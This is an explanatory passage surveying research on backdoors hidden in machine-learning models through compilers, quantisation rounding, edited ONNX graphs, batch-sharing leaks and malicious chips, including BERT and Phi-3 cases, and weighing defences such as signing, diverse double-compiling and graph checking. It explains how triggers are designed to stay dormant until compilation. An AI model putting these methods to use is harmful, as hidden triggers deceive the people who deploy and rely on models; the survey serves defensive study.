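The backdoor worked on 100% of triggered inputs and did not change accuracy on clean ones. Ordinary testing of the compiled model would therefore miss it, and so would a search for the trigger.

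Clifford and colleagues also looked for the branch in the machine code of an infected BERT model, using the reverse-engineering tool Ghidra. The backdoor had added about 600 lines to a function of 12,000 lines, including calls to three new functions whose names hinted at their purpose. An attacker who distributes the compiled file could remove those names, and 114 functions in the file already had generic names. The researchers judge that a defender could find the branch with prior knowledge of the attack, but not in general.

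They then reviewed the available defences, mostly by reasoning from the backdoor's design.

| Defence | Would it stop ImpNet? | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pruning or retraining the weights | No | The backdoor is not in the weights |
| Filtering the training data | No | The backdoor is not in the data |
| Reconstructing the trigger | No | The original model has no trigger, and the compiled one has too many possibilities to search |
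| Compressing each input or adding noise | Perhaps | This can destroy the trigger, but an attacker could design a sturdier one |
| Running the model twice, once with noise added | Perhaps | Very different answers suggest a trigger, but the computing cost doubles |
| Compiling each layer separately | Perhaps | The compiler never sees the whole model, but the attacker could pass the trigger from layer to layer |
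| Reading the compiler's source code | Sometimes | This works only if the source contains the malicious code and someone reads it line by line |
| Signing the model | Not by itself | The signer may have used a malicious compiler |

Signing the compiler as well helps against some versions of the attack. If an attacker replaces the official download with an altered copy, a developer who checks the signature will reject it. But an attacker could contribute a malicious optimisation to the official project. If the reviewers accept it, the next release will contain the backdoor and carry a valid signature. A user who downloads a ready-compiled model can check the compiler only if the publisher has accurately recorded which one it used.

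Clifford and colleagues urge users of safety-critical models to reject precompiled models and proprietary compilers that outsiders cannot verify. This advice is hard to follow when a model ships inside an app, because developers compile at least part of such a model in advance.

### Trusting the tools that build the tools

Reading every line of a compiler's source code does not rule out a backdoor, because another compiler turned that source into the program the developer runs. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Unix co-creator Ken Thompson showed how an attacker could exploit this by making two alterations to a C compiler. The first added a secret way in whenever the compiler compiled the Unix login program. The second added both alterations to the new compiler whenever it compiled a clean copy of its own source code. The attacker could then delete the malicious source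 code, and anyone who used the altered compiler to rebuild the compiler from clean source would get the backdoor again.

David A. Wheeler developed a reply called diverse double-compiling, which uses a second compiler from an independent source. Suppose a developer has a compiler program A, the source code S that supposedly produced it, and an unrelated compiler T. The developer takes three steps:

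1. Compile S with T to get a new compiler, X. Its machine code will differ from A's, because T translates programs in its own way, but X should do the same job.
2. Compile S with X to get Y.
3. Compare Y with A, bit for bit.

If A is an honest build of S that compiled itself, A and X are two versions of the same program, so they should turn S into identical machine code, and Y should match A. If A contains Thompson's self-copying backdoor, T will not have added it to X, so Y will lack it and the comparison will fail. T can be slow, and can even have its own backdoor, as long as that backdoor does not affect this compilation. The method also needs a compiler whose builds are reproducible.

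TVM is written mainly in C++ and Python and does not compile itself, so a self-copying backdoor would have to sit in the tools that build or run it. A defender could check the C++ compiler with Wheeler's method, then use that compiler for a reproducible build of TVM. A match would show that the program corresponds to its source code, but not that the source is harmless. Clifford and colleagues made their changes in one of TVM's Python functions, where anyone reading the source could see them, so a compiler altered this way would still match its source.

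### Honest compilers that activate a backdoor

A compiler can turn a harmless-looking model into a backdoored one even if nobody has tampered with the compiler's source code or build. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with unmodified official compilers.

The attack uses the rounding errors that also make training hard to repeat exactly. A compiler merges and reorders a model's arithmetic to make it run faster. It might replace ((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1 with 0.1x + 0.2, which is algebraically equal but can round differently. Chen and colleagues first measured the effect on three ordinary image classifiers. Compilation changed the outputs by less than a millionth, and the compiled models gave the same labels as the originals for all 100 test images.

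Compiling a model can slightly change the values its neurons compute, and an attacker can design a model in which that difference activates a backdoor. They choose a trigger that pushes some early neurons higher than ordinary images do, then set a threshold between the values the trigger produces before and after compilation. For example, if a triggered image gives 5.000001 in the original model and 5.000002 in the compiled one, a neuron with a threshold of 5.0000015 stays off in the original and switches on after compilation. The attacker trains the later layers to choose the target class when that neuron is on and to answer correctly otherwise.

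Chen and colleagues tested six image classifiers with three compilers (PyTorch's own, TVM and ONNX Runtime), each on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU. Each row of the table covers two classifiers, so 12 combinations.

| Images | ASR from guessing | ASR before compilation | ASR after compilation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | 10% | 9.7–10.8% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | 1% | 1.0–1.5% | 99.9–100% |
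| Tiny ImageNet, 200 classes | 0.5% | 0.6–1.9% | 96.6–100% |

The abstract reports a 100% success rate, which is slightly too high for some of the larger models. Clean accuracy was 0.3 to 3 percentage points lower than in models without the backdoor. On clean images, the original and compiled versions agreed at least 99.9% of the time, so a developer who compared them would see no sign of the backdoor.

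Four backdoor detectors, including Neural Cleanse, gave the uncompiled models scores similar to those of clean ones, because the trigger does nothing before compilation. Running the detectors after compilation would make more sense, but compiled models usually lack the functions for calculating gradients, which Neural Cleanse needs.

The attack also had a success rate of 100% with two other compilers, TensorRT and MLIR, on one small classifier, and about 99% on two language models that classify text. Chen and colleagues could also target a single combination of compiler and hardware. On one model, the attack's success rate was 99.8% with PyTorch's compiler on a GPU and about 11% in the five other combinations. A defender who tested that model on an office computer would learn little about how it behaves on customers' devices.

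Signing cannot stop this attack, because nobody tampers with anything after the attacker publishes the model. The model and the compiler both have valid signatures, and the compiler does what its source code specifies. Anyone who repeats the build gets the same backdoored program. Comparing the intermediate representation before and after compilation shows only normal optimisations, with no added branch.

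Retraining is more useful here. After fine-tuning, the attack success rate of three models fell from about 100% to 24%, 18% and 5%, compared with 10%, 10% and 1% for clean models. The backdoor is probably fragile because it depends on a very narrow gap, and even small changes to the weights can move the neurons' values out of it. Chen and colleagues point out that this is not a complete repair, but a company that fine-tunes every model it downloads would have some protection.

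For high-stakes decisions, a defender could also run the original model alongside the compiled one and investigate any disagreement. The backdoor works only by making the two disagree, so this should catch it without knowledge of the trigger, but it gives up the efficiency that compilation was meant to provide. Alternatively, the defender could use a compiler that preserves the order and rounding of every operation, though the compiled model would run somewhat slower. Chen and colleagues tested neither defence. They note that existing tools for verifying compilers check for logical errors and can't yet handle rounding differences of this kind.

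They also searched for the same weakness in 100 of the most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, which nobody had deliberately prepared for the attack. In 31 of these models, they found patterns that made the compiled version disagree with the original at least 80% of the time. These "natural triggers" are a much smaller threat than a planted one. The search began with images that left the model almost undecided between two classes, and the patterns had to cover a large part of the picture, so an attacker could not print one on a small sticker and expect it to work on any image.

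### Backdoors that appear when a model is quantised

Quantisation gives an attacker a similar opportunity, with much larger rounding errors. Many sets of full-precision weights round to the same quantised weights, so the attacker can look for a set that behaves well before rounding and badly afterwards.

Suppose a trigger activates three inputs to a neuron, with weights 0.6, −0.4 and −0.4, and the backdoor works when their sum is positive. At full precision, the sum is −0.2 and the backdoor stays inactive. Rounding to whole numbers changes the weights to 1, 0 and 0, so the sum becomes 1 and the backdoor works. Real quantisation uses finer steps, but such errors can add up across a network's millions of weights.

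Clifford and colleagues list results from a 2021 paper by Ma and colleagues, whose backdoors stayed dormant at full precision but had an average attack success rate of 99.7% after quantisation, with almost no effect on clean accuracy. Chen and colleagues cite several more papers on quantisation backdoors, including one on language models.

Signatures and rebuilds don't catch a backdoor that appears only when a model is quantised, for the same reason they don't catch one that appears only when an honest compiler compiles it. The developer signs a model that behaves well in tests, someone else quantises it without tampering, and anyone who repeats the quantisation gets an identical file with the same backdoor.

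Unlike a compiled model, a quantised model is still a set of weights in a known architecture, so defenders can run many detectors on it after some conversion. They have to run these checks after quantisation, and a publisher who offers several quantised versions needs to check each one, because a backdoor may appear in only some of them.

### Edits to the exported file

An attacker who can change a finished model file, such as an ONNX export, can add a backdoor directly to its computation graph without a malicious compiler or clever rounding. HiddenLayer named such backdoors ShadowLogic.

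In its original report, HiddenLayer added a branch to the image classifier ResNet that detected bright red pixels. The altered model labelled all 11 test pictures with a red square "tench", a kind of fish, and gave the same pictures their normal labels when the square was absent. A second backdoor, in the object detector YOLO, removed people from the results whenever a cup was also in view. Because it responded to the model's own detections, an attacker could trigger it with an ordinary cup, without altering the image. A third made the language model Phi-3 output a fixed sentence after a trigger word.

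That report says the backdoors persist through fine-tuning, but it describes no fine-tuning experiment. HiddenLayer ran one in August 2025 on the small person-detecting camera model mentioned earlier. For comparison, it also planted an ordinary backdoor in the same model by training on mislabelled pictures.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Trigger success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No backdoor | 76.8% | 36.2% |
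| ShadowLogic | 76.8% | 100% |
| ShadowLogic, after fine-tuning on clean data | 77.4% | 100% |
| Ordinary backdoor | 67.4% | 73.8% |
| Ordinary backdoor, after fine-tuning on clean data | 77.3% | 35.7% |

Fine-tuning left no measurable trace of the ordinary backdoor's effect, since the trigger then "succeeded" just as often as on the model that had never had a backdoor. HiddenLayer writes that fine-tuning more than halved the effect. However, the ordinary backdoor was weak to begin with. It had lowered clean accuracy by 9 points and worked only three-quarters of the time.

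Childress and colleagues say ShadowLogic survives full retraining on ImageNet, but HiddenLayer reports only this short run on a model with two classes. The retraining claim is still plausible because the branch, like the architectural backdoors of Langford and colleagues, contains no weights for training to change.

The backdoor also survived conversion from PyTorch to ONNX and then to NVIDIA's TensorRT format. Each conversion creates a new file, which a signature on the PyTorch version doesn't cover. Signing works well against ShadowLogic if the publisher compares the graph of the exact file users will run with a trusted reference, then signs that file, and users verify the signature. If the comparison reveals an added branch, the publisher can excise it before signing.

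### Leaks between users who share a batch

Most backdoors change the model's answer to the attacker's own input. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) describes some that affect other users. Servers often run several users' requests through a model together, in a batch, to use the hardware more efficiently. The model should keep the requests separate, but a few extra operations in its graph can copy data from one user's place in the batch to another's.

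When the attacker's prompt starts with a secret marker, the model can send the attacker another user's answer, or give that user an answer the attacker chose. Küchler and colleagues did not measure these two attacks, because copying data this way always works once the trigger is active. They did test a third attack, which changes how the model treats the other user's prompt. At the best point in each of three language models, it made the model repeat the victim's prompt in 88% to 100% of trials, compared with 5% to 8% normally. The attacker can't choose who shares their batch, so spying on a particular person would be difficult.

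A tester who sends one request at a time would never see the problem, because there is no other user whose data could leak. Küchler and colleagues therefore wrote a program that checks the graph without running the model on real data. It gives each user in the batch a number and attaches two labels to every value in the graph, the lowest and highest numbers of the users whose input could have influenced it. When an operation combines values labelled (a, b) and (c, d), the result gets the label

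(min(a, c), max(b, d)).

A value that depends only on user 2 has the label (2, 2). Adding a weight leaves the label unchanged, because weights belong to no user and have the neutral label (+∞, −∞). Adding a value from user 3 changes the label to (2, 3), and the differing numbers show that data from different users has mixed. No later operation can make the two numbers equal again. If every part of each user's output has only that user's number, the program has proved that nothing leaks between users through the graph.

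The researchers ran the checker on 1,680 ONNX files from 519 public repositories. It proved 361 safe, found leaks in 269 and reached neither verdict on the other 1,050. The checker needs fixed data sizes, a clear batch dimension and a rule for every operation in the graph, and many real models do not meet those conditions.

None of the 269 leaks appears to be malicious. They all came from a standard operation that quantises numbers while the model runs, setting its scale from the smallest and largest values in the whole batch. If one user's values run from 0 to 10, for example, 256 levels give steps of about 0.04. If another user's request in the same batch contains a value of 100, the steps grow to about 0.4, and the first user's numbers become less precise. One user's input can therefore slightly affect another's result, though Küchler and colleagues think an attacker would find this hard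 to exploit.

Even the most complex models took less than 30 minutes to check, which makes this one of the few defences here that offer a proof in a reasonable time. The proof covers only one set of input sizes, so an operator has to repeat the check for every set it uses. It also covers only leaks between users, so the check would pass a ShadowLogic branch that changes the attacker's own result. The proof holds only if the compiler is trustworthy, because a compiler like ImpNet could add the leak after the check. Signing the checked file at least lets the server confirm that it is loading the graph that was checked.

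### What scans of public models have found

These demonstrations all come from researchers, and evidence of architectural backdoors in real use is weak. The most often cited figure comes from Protect AI, a company that scans models on Hugging Face. *4M Models Scanned* (2025) reports that by 1 April 2025 the company's Guardian scanner had examined 4.47 million model versions and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models.

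Those totals include every type of threat that Guardian looks for, such as files that run malicious code when opened. Protect AI gives no separate count of architectural backdoors. Childress and colleagues greatly overstate what the scan found when they present the total as evidence of sub-graphs that resemble architectural backdoors.

They also contradict themselves about how strong the evidence is. In one section, they call the flagged models suspicious but unconfirmed, because nobody has publicly shown that a trigger works. In another, they describe the same kind of finding as the "first confirmed examples" of compiler-level backdoors in the wild, and say the branches lay dormant until a trigger arrived.

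*Understanding Model Threats*, Palo Alto Networks' guide to scanner warnings, describes an architectural backdoor as typically a parallel path from the model's input to its output. It does not mention testing whether any input activates the path, and a harmless model can also have such a path.

In *security warning on model.onnx*, the Hugging Face user hugging-joe asked the research group Minish Lab why Guardian had flagged its model potion-base-8M. Minish Lab replied that it believed the warning was a false positive, probably caused by the model's unusual design, and pointed to its public export code. A publisher's denial proves little by itself, but anyone can use that code to repeat the export and compare the result.

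Models from well-known publishers receive these warnings too. Palo Alto Networks' *nvidia / GEAR-SONIC* shows a July 2026 scan that marked a model in NVIDIA's repository "Suspicious" for the same reason. A valid signature could confirm that NVIDIA published the file, but someone would still have to examine the path to find out what it does.

### A backdoor split between the model and the chip

*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) splits a backdoor between the model and the chip. The paper considers customers who send a model to an outside company that builds specialised chips for devices such as cameras and cars. It does not cover ordinary GPUs and processors.

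In the simplest version, the attacker changes one neuron so that it responds unusually strongly to a trigger. The rest of the model is unaffected and still classifies triggered images correctly. A small circuit on the chip monitors the neuron's output, and when it detects the strong response, a second circuit raises the score of the attacker's class. The circuits only have to compare a few bits, because the neuron handles the harder task of recognising the trigger.

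On the malicious chip, the attack success rate (ASR) was 100% for handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, German traffic signs and ImageNet. In the model alone, it was at most 0.6%, so unlearning has almost nothing to correct. Clean accuracy fell by no more than 2.6 points.

Amgain and colleagues used chip-design software to estimate that the extra circuits could add as little as 0.01% to the chip's area and power use. They argue that inspectors could not distinguish so small an increase from normal manufacturing variation. For that reason they did not test any methods of detecting malicious hardware, so their claim that the circuits are undetectable is a prediction. They also describe a version that monitors three neurons in different layers, for use against defenders who examine the first layer closely.

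Signing a model protects against only part of this attack. If the chip company alters a customer's signed model, the weights no longer match the signature. But to detect the mismatch, the customer would have to read the weights back from the finished chip, which Amgain and colleagues consider practically impossible, and a malicious chip could return the original weights anyway. If the downloaded model already contained the altered neuron, the signature would be valid. A file's signature also can't reveal an extra circuit in the chip. Running the same inputs on an independent processor could expose the attack, but only if one of the inputs contains the trigger.

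The table compares five checks for each way of adding a backdoor. Nobody has measured most of these combinations, so the entries follow from how the attacks and checks work. "Yes" means a defender who does the check properly should notice the change.

| How the backdoor gets in | Signed model files | Signed compiler | Reproducible build | IR comparison | Testing the final binary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
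| Someone swaps the compiler for a malicious copy (ImpNet) | No | Yes | Yes, if the second builder has a clean compiler | Yes, if an independent tool extracts the final graph | Only with the trigger |
| The official compiler contains malicious code | No | No | No, if both builders use that compiler | Yes, if an independent tool extracts the final graph | Only with the trigger |
| An honest compiler's rounding activates it | No | No | No | No | Only with the trigger, using the same compiler and hardware |
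| Quantisation activates it | No | No | No | No | With the trigger, or perhaps with a detector |
| Someone edits the exported file (ShadowLogic, batch leaks) | Yes, if the publisher signed that file before the edit | No | Yes, from a clean original | Yes | Only with the trigger, and for batch leaks with several users' inputs |
| The model and chip each contain part of it (HAMLOCK) | Only if someone alters the weights after signing and the customer can read them | No | No, for the chip | No | Only with the trigger, on the actual chip |
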